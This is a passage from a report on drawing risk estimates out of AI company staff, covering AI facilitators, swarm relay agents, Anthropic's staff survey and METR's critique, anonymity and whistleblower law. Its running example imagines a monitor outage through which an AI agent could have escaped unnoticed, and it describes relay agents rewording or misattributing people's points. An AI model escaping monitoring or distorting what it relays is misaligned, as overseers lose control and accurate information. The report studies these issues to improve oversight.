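Devil's-advocate messages may not prevent this. Agreement rose in the hiring task even though most members of the facilitated groups saw at least one. The outcome probably depends heavily on the facilitator's instructions. Parisi and colleagues told their facilitators to help groups reach consensus, and gave groups more influence over the money if they agreed. A facilitator for risk estimates should instead have instructions to find out why people disagree and to stop once the reasons are clear. Employees should then give their second estimates in private, as in IDEA.

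The best-known AI system for finding agreement is the *Habermas Machine*, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Its participants don't talk to one another; each writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows participants the winning statements. Participants then criticise the one they like best, and the system writes a revised version in the same way. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and the process left groups less divided.

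A common statement differs from a pooled estimate. Two employees who put the risk at 1% and 15% could both endorse the statement "The model could cause serious harm, and the company should repair its monitoring before release." The statement may be true and useful, but the board can't learn from it how likely the harm is. The Habermas Machine selects statements that people will accept, and vague wording is often easier to accept. A pooled estimate of 5% might satisfy neither employee and still be closer to the truth than either of their answers. The company could use a system like this to agree on the wording of its question or on how to respond to the result, without using it to change the estimates.

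### Groups with seniors and juniors

The city, charity and hiring experiments all recruited strangers online. The participants met once, mostly used nicknames, and had no bosses in the group. None of the experiments shows whether a facilitator would help an engineer contradict a research director.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 South Koreans into groups of four and randomly made three members of each group "seniors" and one a "junior". They told the juniors that their pay depended on how the seniors judged them. The groups made company decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bolder one, so the junior usually disagreed with the rest of the group.

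Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell that the objection came from a group member.

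The AI's own counterarguments made juniors happier with the process, which they rated 4.9 out of seven, compared with 3.8 without AI. But the private channel, which the researchers had designed to protect juniors, lowered their rating to 2.9 and made them feel less safe speaking up than juniors without AI (3.2 against 4.3). Some seniors said they had ignored the messages because they came from an AI. One junior had expected an opinion to carry more weight if the AI presented it, and felt intimidated when it didn't. Only twelve juniors tried each version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

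Across the whole experiment, about 80% of the decisions matched what the seniors wanted. This suggests that a junior can feel better about a discussion without having much influence on its result. It doesn't show that the groups decided badly, because there was no correct answer.

These findings matter for the idea of having an AI reword employees' reasons so that nobody can tell who wrote them. Lee and colleagues' system hid the author so completely that the objection seemed to come from no one in the group. In Delphi, everybody knows that each reason comes from one of the experts, but not which one. The director would have more reason to take a monitoring failure seriously if the facilitator said that a colleague had reported it than if the AI seemed to have made it up. Lee and colleagues didn't test a version in which the group knew the objection came from one of its members.

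## Linking many small groups through AI agents

If 48 people share an hour of speaking time equally, each gets 75 seconds. If they split into eight groups of six, each gets ten minutes, because eight people can talk at once. With thirty-second turns, splitting up also cuts the wait between turns from 23.5 minutes to 2.5 minutes.

A company can split its staff into small groups without AI, but each person then hears only their own group's discussion. Suppose it consults 48 staff instead of twelve and assigns them at random to eight groups of six. Each person hears about an eighth of the discussion. The engineer who knows about the monitoring failure has an 11% chance (5 in 47) of being in the same group as the security colleague who knows about the odd outside connections. The chance that these two and the evaluation specialist who knows about the outdated safety tests are all in one group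 is below 1%. In a conversational swarm, relay agents carry points between the groups, which is meant to bring these facts together even when the people who know them are in different groups.

### What separate groups can do without links

Separate groups can do well without any AI. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then had one minute to agree on each answer in groups of five, and finally revised their individual answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

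Discussion made people's answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, which made the crowd's average more accurate. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number from people in one group.

Linking the groups could remove some of the benefit of averaging their estimates. Suppose eight groups' estimates are each typically off by 4 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the eight is typically off by 1.4 points. If the links raise the correlation between their errors to 0.5, the average is typically off by 3 points. To offset that, the links would have to cut each group's own typical error from 4 points to about 1.9.

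That could happen if all eight groups were relying on the outdated safety tests and a single relayed fact corrected their mistake. Linking groups therefore makes the most sense when only a few people hold the important facts.

### How a point travels between groups

Unanimous AI, an American company, developed this method and sells it on a platform called Thinkscape. Its researchers call the method "conversational swarm intelligence" or, more recently, "Hyperchat AI". The software divides people into groups of four to seven and adds a relay agent to each group. The groups are this small because conversations tend to turn into a series of monologues as groups approach ten members.

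Suppose the engineer is in group 3 and types, "The monitor was off for two weeks in March, so an agent could have got out unnoticed. Maybe 15%?" The other five members think the risk is about 2%.

The relay agent first has to summarise the discussion. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enhances Groupwise Deliberation* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2023), a language model processed each group's latest messages every 45 to 65 seconds. It listed new suggestions, comments for and against earlier ones, and how strongly people seemed to hold their views.

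The engineer's argument could be lost at this point. In the gumball experiment in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study*, the researchers configured the agents to pass on each group's top choices and the main reasons for them. Group 3's top choice is 2%, so an agent with those instructions might omit the monitor. The engineer's "maybe" could also weaken the argument, because agents adjust their wording to convey how strongly a group feels, according to *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025). If the engineer hedged out of fear, the other groups will receive the argument in weaker terms than it deserves.

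The software then has to choose where to send the point. In the first pilot study, each agent passed summaries to one neighbouring group about once a minute. If eight groups pass messages round a ring in one direction, a point needs seven relays to reach the last group. If each relay has a 90% chance of preserving the detail that the monitor was off for two weeks, that detail has a 48% chance of reaching the last group.

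Later versions can send a point directly between any two groups. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching routine that records the points each group has encountered and its prevailing opinion, then picks a point new to the group that should challenge it as much as possible. This is the most promising feature for estimating risk, because a group that has settled on 2% should receive the best argument for a higher figure. A facilitator working with one group can only ask whether anyone in it has such an argument.

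The number of messages limits how many points each group can receive from the others. In a 2025 brainstorming study, agents passed on ideas every 30 to 60 seconds, which would allow each group 60 to 120 messages in an hour. If eight groups each raise ten different points, there is probably time for each group to receive all 70 points from the others. With 400 people in 80 groups, there would be 790 points from other groups, and each group could receive only 8 to 15% of them. Relaying also reduces the time people have to speak. If an agent reads out an average of 40 words per minute of the session, at normal speaking speed, it uses more than a quarter of the hour and cuts each person's speaking time from ten minutes to about seven.

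When the point reaches group 5, that group's agent might say that it has been observing group 3, or it might say "From my perspective" and present the point as its own. The developers tell participants beforehand that the agents' comments come from other groups, but the second wording makes this easy to forget. The agent might also turn "off for two weeks in March" into "monitoring has been unreliable", which is vaguer and more alarming. Nobody in group 5 can ask the engineer directly what happened, so they can only raise the question and hope that the agents carry it back.

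Finally, the point can start to look more widely held than it is. If somebody in group 5 repeats it, that group's agent may pass it to group 6 as group 5's view. The matching routine is supposed to send each group only new points, but it could treat a reworded point as new. Group 6 might then think two groups each know of a different failure. If each failure would triple the odds, group 6's members would raise a 2% estimate to 15.5% instead of 5.8%.

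Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, describes safeguards such as labelling each relayed comment with the group or groups it came from and letting organisers audit the agents' messages afterwards. For risk estimates, the label should also show how many people raised the point before any agent relayed it. The papers on the 48-person, brainstorming and basketball studies don't report how often relayed messages matched what people had said, so it isn't clear how common these distortions are.

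### How the software counts support

At the end, the software calculates the group's answer from the conversation. In the basketball study, groups predicted which team would "beat the spread", meaning do better than a handicap that bookmakers set to make the bet roughly even. They also chose whether to stake 10 or 20 points on their prediction. A language model judged from each person's messages how much they supported each of the four options. The group's score was

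−2a₂₀ − a₁₀ + b₁₀ + 2b₂₀,

where a₂₀ is the share of support for staking 20 points on team A, and so on. A negative score meant team A, and a positive one meant team B.

This gives confident people more weight. If three people sound sure of team A (−2 each) and five lean hesitantly towards team B (+1 each), the total is −1, and the group's prediction is team A. In a risk meeting, a similar rule could give a director who sounds certain twice the weight of a hesitant engineer. In the 48-person study, anyone who didn't mention an option counted as having a preference of zero for it, even if they had been afraid to say what they thought.

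Participants in the basketball study could also see a live chart of opinion, first for their own group, then for one or two others as well, and eventually for everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that gradually widening the view limits social influence. But people still see where the majority stands before they have finished deciding. The students in Zurich did too, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

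A company could use a swarm for discussion without its tally or chart, and collect and combine private estimates as in IDEA.

### Comparisons with a crowded chat room

The first studies of swarms measured how much people wrote. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a Pilot Study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2023), about 25 people discussed eight chess puzzles and two questions about AI ethics, half of them in one chat room and half in a swarm of five groups. People made 30% more contributions in the swarm (9.5 each, compared with 7.3), and the variance was 7.2% lower. The standard deviation fell by about a quarter relative to the average, but it was still about as large as the average, so participation remained very uneven. The paper doesn't report whether the swarm solved more of the chess puzzles.

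The 48-person study had two sessions with different participants. Each group spent six minutes discussing which jobs AI puts most at risk and six discussing the biggest risk from AI, using a chat room for one question and a swarm for the other. People wrote 51% more text in the swarm.

Rosenberg and colleagues compared the most and least vocal members by dividing the number of characters written by someone at the 90th percentile by the number written by someone at the 10th. This ratio was 37% higher in the chat room than in the swarm. They describe the result as a 37% decrease in the swarm, but the decrease is 27%. When they counted messages instead of characters, the ratio was only 13% higher in the chat room.

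A chat room with 48 people is a weak baseline. At the rates in this study, a new message appeared about every 1.8 seconds, and members would have had to read about 300 words a minute to keep up. A group of six writing at the swarm's rate would produce about six messages a minute, plus whatever the agent relayed. The smaller group size alone could therefore explain the extra writing. The study had no unlinked small groups to test this. It also had no nominal group, which is the proper baseline for a claim about producing ideas.

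The same problem affects *Large-scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2025). Two groups of about 75 people each spent twelve minutes thinking of new uses for traffic cones and twelve minutes on toilet plungers. Each group used one big chat room for one object and a swarm of about 15 smaller groups for the other, with the order reversed between the two groups. Of the 147 people who completed a survey afterwards, 75% preferred the swarm, and more than 80% felt more heard in it. Most also thought it produced better answers.

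But Rosenberg and colleagues didn't report how many different ideas people had in each condition, or ask independent raters to judge the ideas. As with other group brainstorming, the participants' own opinion is weak evidence that the swarm produced better ideas. The finding that they felt heard is more useful, since employees who feel ignored may stop contributing, but it doesn't show that a company would get a longer list of risks from a swarm than from 75 people writing alone.

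### Comparisons with people answering alone

Other studies did measure accuracy. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, groups of about 35 people answered IQ test questions that involved completing visual patterns. Swarms got 80.5% right, compared with 45.7% for the average person working alone. The researchers converted these scores to IQs of 128 and 100.

They also simulated pooled answers by repeatedly drawing people who had taken the test alone, sorting them into small groups, and taking the most popular answer in each group and then across groups. The pooled answers scored 64.1%, or an IQ of 115. The 13-point difference doesn't measure what relay agents add, because the people in the simulated groups never spoke to one another. In a real small group, one person who sees the pattern can explain it to the others without an agent's help.

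The gumball experiment is closer to estimating a risk because participants had to estimate a number. A swarm of 241 people in 47 groups was off by 12%, while the average of the same people's survey answers was off by 25%. The experiment used one jar, and people chose from ten possible answers. Navajas and colleagues' unlinked groups also roughly halved the error of a large crowd's average. The questions were too different for a close comparison, but a gain of this size doesn't require relay agents.

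In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 American football fans chose players for a fantasy team each week for eleven weeks. Their swarms averaged 86.8 points, compared with 74.2 for a team made up of the most popular survey choice for each position. The survey team was a weak baseline, because choosing each position separately is a poor way to spend a fixed budget, and it scored lower than the median individual (77.2). The fans had also filled in the survey first, so the swarm gave them a second chance to think.

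Two later studies tested forecasts of real games. Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, had swarms of about 24 fans predict 59 baseball games. The researchers highlight the 27 high-confidence predictions, of which 78% were right. Only 41% of the other 32 were right. Across all 59 games, the swarms got about 58% right, compared with the roughly 55% that the betting odds implied, a difference of fewer than two games.

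In the basketball study, swarms of 25 to 30 fans got 31 of 50 predictions right, or 62%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68% when the researchers left out the quarter of games with the least conversation, but they based that cut-off on the same data. In the baseball study, more conversation was associated with better results for confident predictions and worse results for hesitant ones.

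The basketball fans' private predictions before the discussion were right 52% of the time on average. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how accurate a simple majority vote would have been. If 27 people are each right 52% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority is right about 58% of the time. The fans' errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but majority voting might still explain part of the swarm's advantage.

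Neither study had participants estimate the probability of a rare event. Predicting which of two teams will win is very different from judging whether the risk of a harm is 1% or 10%, and fans can learn from hundreds of earlier games.

Unanimous AI has a financial interest in these results. Its staff are the lead authors of all the swarm studies described here and most of the authors of several, although half of the brainstorming study's authors work at Carnegie Mellon University. Every published trial of a swarm appears to have at least one author from the company. In a press release, Unanimous AI (2026) announced that its basketball swarms had beaten Polymarket, a large prediction market, by 62% to 55%, a difference of fewer than four games in 50.

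The company has already used a design that could show what the links contribute. Schumann and colleagues tested their scouting agents by randomly giving an agent to half of the small groups, then switching which groups had one after each question. Groups with an agent had 25% less error when predicting which baseball team would win, but no reliable advantage when predicting the total number of runs. Researchers could switch relay agents on and off in the same way, while keeping the small groups and the method of combining their answers the same.

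### Does a senior person's influence stay local?

The developers claim that a swarm limits the influence of bosses and forceful personalities. A director can sway only one group directly, and *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* argues that the director's ideas must then win support elsewhere on their merits. All the groups also start talking at once, so no first speaker can set the direction for everyone.

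The arithmetic supports this if the director's view stays in one group. Suppose the director puts the risk at 1% and the other 47 employees put it at 10%. If everyone else moves halfway towards the director in a single meeting, the average estimate falls to 5.4%. If only the five others in the director's group move halfway, it falls to 9.3%.

But a relay agent may spread the director's view to the other groups. The director says the safeguard will hold, the five others agree because of who said it, and the agent reports that group 1 is confident the risk is only 1%. The remaining 42 employees hear what seems to be the considered view of six colleagues. If each moves a quarter of the way towards 1%, the average falls to 7.4%. They might have discounted the claim if they had known it came from a director who wants to release the model, or given it more weight if they had known the director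 had seen new test results.

The claim is most likely to hold when agents relay reasons without reporting how many people agreed, and when the other groups know enough to judge those reasons. It is less likely to hold when there are many managers. If eight of the 48 employees are managers and the software assigns people at random, on average only two or three of the eight groups will have no manager. Managers who have heard the same reassuring briefing could also repeat it in several groups, which would look like independent agreement.

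Putting all the managers in one or two groups would let most of the junior employees talk without a boss present. An agent could still relay the managers' shared view, but employees could at least see from the label which group it came from. None of the swarm studies tested this, because their participants were students or paid strangers with no boss in the group.

An agent could help colleagues decide how much to trust a claim by saying it came from one person who has seen the safeguard's latest test results, but that detail might identify the director.

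## Risk judgements from AI developers' own staff

At least one AI developer has based a risk judgement mainly on what its employees thought. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. AI that can do AI research might speed up the development of more dangerous AI, so Anthropic had committed to extra precautions if a model reached that level.

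### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company turned to its staff because the model scored so well on most of the automated tests that the company could no longer use those tests to show it fell short of a human researcher.

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. Its previous surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that this has a disadvantage, since people who seldom use a model know less about what it can do.

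The main question was whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, if engineers improved the tools and software around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely and three said it was likely. The other two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

Several of these five had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. Anthropic then stated in the system card and its *Risk Report* (2026) that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

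Anthropic published the original answers in the system card and admitted there that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model.

### METR's criticisms

Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five employees never directly answered the main question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

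The answer options were a more serious problem. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as 16 who thought it was 49%. If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

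METR also thought the wording might nudge people towards low answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so an employee who did expect to see them had to disagree with the heading.

Anthropic's choice of whom to contact could also have lowered the result. Suppose three of the five people who said yes had misunderstood the question and meant no, while two of the eleven who said no had misunderstood it and meant yes. The correct count of yes answers would be four. Asking all 16 to clarify their answers would produce that count, but asking only the five would produce a count of two. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to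 expect that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

An AI facilitator could make it easy to treat all 16 people equally. It could ask each of them the same clarifying questions before anyone in the company saw the responses, and then let them confirm or change their answers.

METR considered the small sample a minor weakness. If a sixth of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic can evidently reach more people, since it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude.

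METR also had a more basic doubt, which a larger sample would not have resolved, about whether employees can judge such things accurately at all. Its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of people's answers about how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time using a model could say what the model might achieve with better tools.

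METR also objected to the question itself, because progress could become dangerously fast even if no model had fully replaced a researcher. For example, AI could do all the engineering and run and analyse every experiment while people still chose the overall direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR's own tests also suggested that the risk was low. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been given only the evidence in the original report. The survey's result may have been correct, but the same form could have produced it for a much riskier model.

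### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 employees for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One employee thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its tools. Anthropic didn't hold a clarifying conversation this time, but suspected that one would lower these numbers, as it had before.

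Before any follow-up, five of 16 employees gave worrying answers about the first model and five of 18 about the second. The proportion hardly changed, although Anthropic's own measurements put the second model above the previous trend. With so few people, the similarity could easily be due to chance. Staff may also expect more of an entry-level researcher once AI has taken over the easier parts of the job, in which case real progress would not show up in the survey.

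Anthropic came to rely mostly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, rather than on the survey. The officer had talked to employees and observed their work. This judgement still draws on what staff know, but one person decides how much weight to give each of them, and outsiders can't check that weighting. Anthropic conceded that the basis for the judgement was difficult to show.

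Anthropic also investigated early internal claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution turned out to be smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. Anthropic noted that checking only the positive claims could have biased this exercise. METR had made much the same objection to the follow-up conversations.

Anthropic employees estimated that Mythos made them roughly four times as productive on average. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, nobody outside the company can tell what this means. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI helps the company as much as making every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast, which would be a much larger effect. Someone who uses AI for chores they would otherwise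 have skipped might report a large gain in the first sense and a small one in the second. Redwood Research guessed that the gain in the second sense was only about 1.55 times.

Redwood Research would like an outside organisation to survey employees, managers and leaders in the same way at every AI company. It would also rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the question than from an unbiased sample. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction when it stopped concentrating on heavy users. A company could survey both an unbiased sample and employees who have thought carefully about the question, and report their answers separately.

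The tables of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) have no heading for a staff survey. Their headings cover the models' shortcomings compared with human researchers, measures of how fast the company's research is moving, and outside testing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, describes a test in the company's August risk report that measures how well models can substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and a more capable internal model scored 62.8%. A score like this is harder to influence than an opinion, but someone still has to decide which tasks represent a researcher's job.

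No other AI developer appears to have published a risk judgement based mainly on a staff survey.

### Why employees differ from laboratory volunteers

The volunteers in the hiring experiment with AI facilitators could win a bonus of $1.50. AI companies typically pay their employees partly in shares. Shortly before Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the company could be worth $2 trillion. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if an alarming estimate delayed a release and the share price fell by 5%.

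Deliberately giving a low estimate would do little to prevent this, because an employee in a group of twelve who says 3% instead of 15% lowers the average by only one percentage point. Money is more likely to affect estimates by making employees reluctant to believe in a danger that threatens their savings. An employee biased in this way can be sincere, so anonymity won't remove the bias.

Some employees have reasons to give high estimates. A safety team may get more staff and computing power if the danger looks serious, and an employee who wants the company to stop training new models might exaggerate to persuade the board. Even the median wouldn't correct for this if most of the group were biased in the same direction.

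Colleagues also share beliefs. Anthropic stated in its February risk report that continuing to develop AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Most people who choose to work there presumably agree, and they read the same internal documents and talk to the same experts, so their errors are probably correlated. A few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement might add more than another dozen employees would.

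Confidentiality can stop employees from sharing facts even with one another. If the security specialist investigated the odd outside connections under a rule of secrecy, the specialist can't mention them in a meeting, even if a facilitator encourages it. An AI facilitator could also leak such a fact by reading it in one person's private notes and repeating it in a public summary. The company should decide beforehand who may hear what. If those limits rule out an open discussion, the company could form a smaller group of people with permission to see everything relevant, and report that group's estimate separately.

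Managers may also see the answers. Anthropic could contact the five employees only because somebody knew who they were. Even if those conversations were friendly, an employee who wants to avoid one next time can tick "unlikely". This effect might go unnoticed, since Diehl and Stroebe's students held back ideas in front of an audience without reporting feeling uneasy.

Finally, the average risk estimate can fall because worried employees leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In a group of twelve where eight employees put the risk at 2% and four put it at 20%, the average is 8%. If two of those four resign and the company asks the remaining ten again, the average falls to 5.6%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the model is no safer.

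A company that repeats its survey could check for this by comparing answers only from people who responded both times, and by asking employees for a final estimate when they leave. Correcting for who chose to join is harder. Some people take jobs at AI companies because they are worried about the technology, and others because they aren't, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

### What staff have said in public

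After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with the warning. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

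These numbers can't be averaged with each other or with an estimate for the company's new model, because they are estimates of different things. Hubinger gave a time limit and a specific outcome, while Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes. In the same month as Hubinger's statement, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both could be right, since the rating covers existing models, while Hubinger's estimate includes whatever the industry might build in the next ten years. A survey that doesn't specify which models it covers could mix the two kinds of estimate.

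The employees Mills interviewed in November disagreed about whether to stop training. Several also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

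Mills's sources can't show what share of employees hold such views, because the companies employ thousands and frightened employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than unworried ones. Hubinger and Amodei aren't typical employees either.

These statements are useful evidence of how widely opinions vary. If a company asks twelve employees about serious long-term risks and every answer falls between 3% and 5%, it should ask why none of them resemble the views of people who talk to reporters. The twelve may be unrepresentative, or the worried ones may not have felt free to say so.

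### How much anonymity is possible

Employees can still be identified from a form that leaves out their names. Suppose 48 employees each give their team, seniority and office, and there are six teams, four levels of seniority and two offices. That makes 48 possible combinations, or one per employee on average, so a manager could easily identify many of the employees.

Averages can also reveal individual answers. If the company reports that twelve employees' estimates averaged 5%, and later that the eleven outside the security team averaged 4.1%, anyone can work out that the one security specialist said about 15% (12 × 5 − 11 × 4.1 = 14.9). The organisers should decide in advance which averages to publish, and avoid publishing averages for two groups that differ by only one or two people.

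Written reasons are harder to keep anonymous. Colleagues recognise each other's favourite phrases, and a company that stores years of an employee's messages could ask a language model to compare their style with that of an anonymous comment. An AI facilitator can disguise the style by rewriting every comment in the same plain language.

Rewriting may also change the meaning. Suppose the engineer writes, "The monitor was off for two weeks in March and I don't think anyone has gone through the logs. I'd be surprised if the risk was below 10%." A careless paraphrase might be, "There were some gaps in monitoring this spring, and the risk may be around 10%." This omits how long the monitor was off and that the logs may be unread, and it turns a rough lower limit into a best guess. Besides asking the engineer to approve the new version, the organisers could collect numbers, dates and system names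 in separate boxes that the AI can't edit.

Paraphrasing a comment cannot hide who knew the fact it reports. If only three people knew that a monitor was off during testing, their director can narrow the author down to those three, however the comment is worded. A vaguer version ("a safeguard was unavailable for part of the testing period") protects the author better but gives colleagues less information. This conflict is hard to avoid because a fact that few people know is the kind that a group most needs to hear.

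The organisers could give everyone a list of every monitoring failure in the company's logs, so that nobody has to take responsibility for mentioning any particular failure. They could do the same for failed tests, overruled objections and safeguards that staff switched off. This works only for things that somebody recorded, so an engineer who merely suspects that a test was too easy still has to say so.

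Full anonymity would also have prevented Anthropic from clarifying the five answers. A compromise is to give each employee a random code and have a trusted outside administrator keep the list linking codes to names. The facilitator could then question employee 7 about an unclear answer without anyone at the company learning who that was.

### Who should run the facilitator

The employer is well placed to run the AI facilitator because it already has the staff, the confidential records and a capable model, but it also wants to release the product that its employees are judging. If it runs the facilitator, it can choose the questions, read the private messages and decide whose answers need a second look.

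A developer may also be tempted to use its own model to facilitate the elicitation. Anthropic used Claude to search internal reports for examples of Mythos Preview's failures and summarise them, although people checked the results. Anthropic's September system card includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of Claude. These may be reasonable ways to save time, but an employee might hesitate to tell a model that its successor is dangerous, especially if the conversation is stored on the company's computers.

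A company should scrutinize the wording of a facilitator's instructions as closely as METR scrutinized the survey. Telling the facilitator to ask about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" would repeat the nudge in every conversation. In experiments, even facilitators with neutral instructions have steered groups, so the company should show employees the full instructions beforehand.

An outside organisation would have less reason to want a low estimate, though it may depend on the company for access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, its confidentiality agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR hopes to do without such vetoes in future. In its pilot with four developers, METR let the companies withhold confidential evidence but gave them no editorial control over its public report.

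The second arrangement would suit a staff elicitation better. A company has good reason to remove the details of an unfixed security flaw, but it shouldn't be able to block the estimate. To prevent the company from quietly dropping an unwelcome result, the outside organisation could announce the exercise before it begins and send the estimate to the company's board and managers at the same time. METR also has experience of asking technical workers directly. In early 2026 it surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools.

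Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi, who recommended that it request one next time. A body like this could commission a staff elicitation without waiting for managers to propose one.

The outside organisation would still need a model. To avoid sending secrets to a rival company, it could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a computer with no internet connection. This model might be less capable than the developer's best, but collecting twelve people's reasons and asking follow-up questions doesn't require the best model.

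Somebody also has to decide how long to keep the transcripts. Auditors need them to check whether the facilitator steered the group or altered somebody's meaning. But as long as they exist, a hacker could steal them, a new manager could demand to see them, or a court could order the company to hand them over. The outside organisation could hold the transcripts for a fixed period, such as three months, complete its audit, and then delete the employees' messages but keep the facilitator's instructions and the final estimates. It should set this schedule before the meeting, because deleting records after a dispute has begun would look bad and may be illegal.

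### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws give some protection, mainly to employees who report a danger or a breach of the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through such a risk, and must report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person at the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

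The Californian protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude a product manager. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who fears only the $100 million break-in that the company asked about might therefore not be protected. A bare estimate of 15% may also not be specific enough. A report that a monitor failed for two weeks and that nobody read the logs probably comes closer.

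These protections also don't clearly cover an employee who tells a private organisation such as METR something confidential during an elicitation. Before the exercise, the company should promise in writing that employees may share relevant information with the organisers, and that it will not try to identify them or punish them for their answers.
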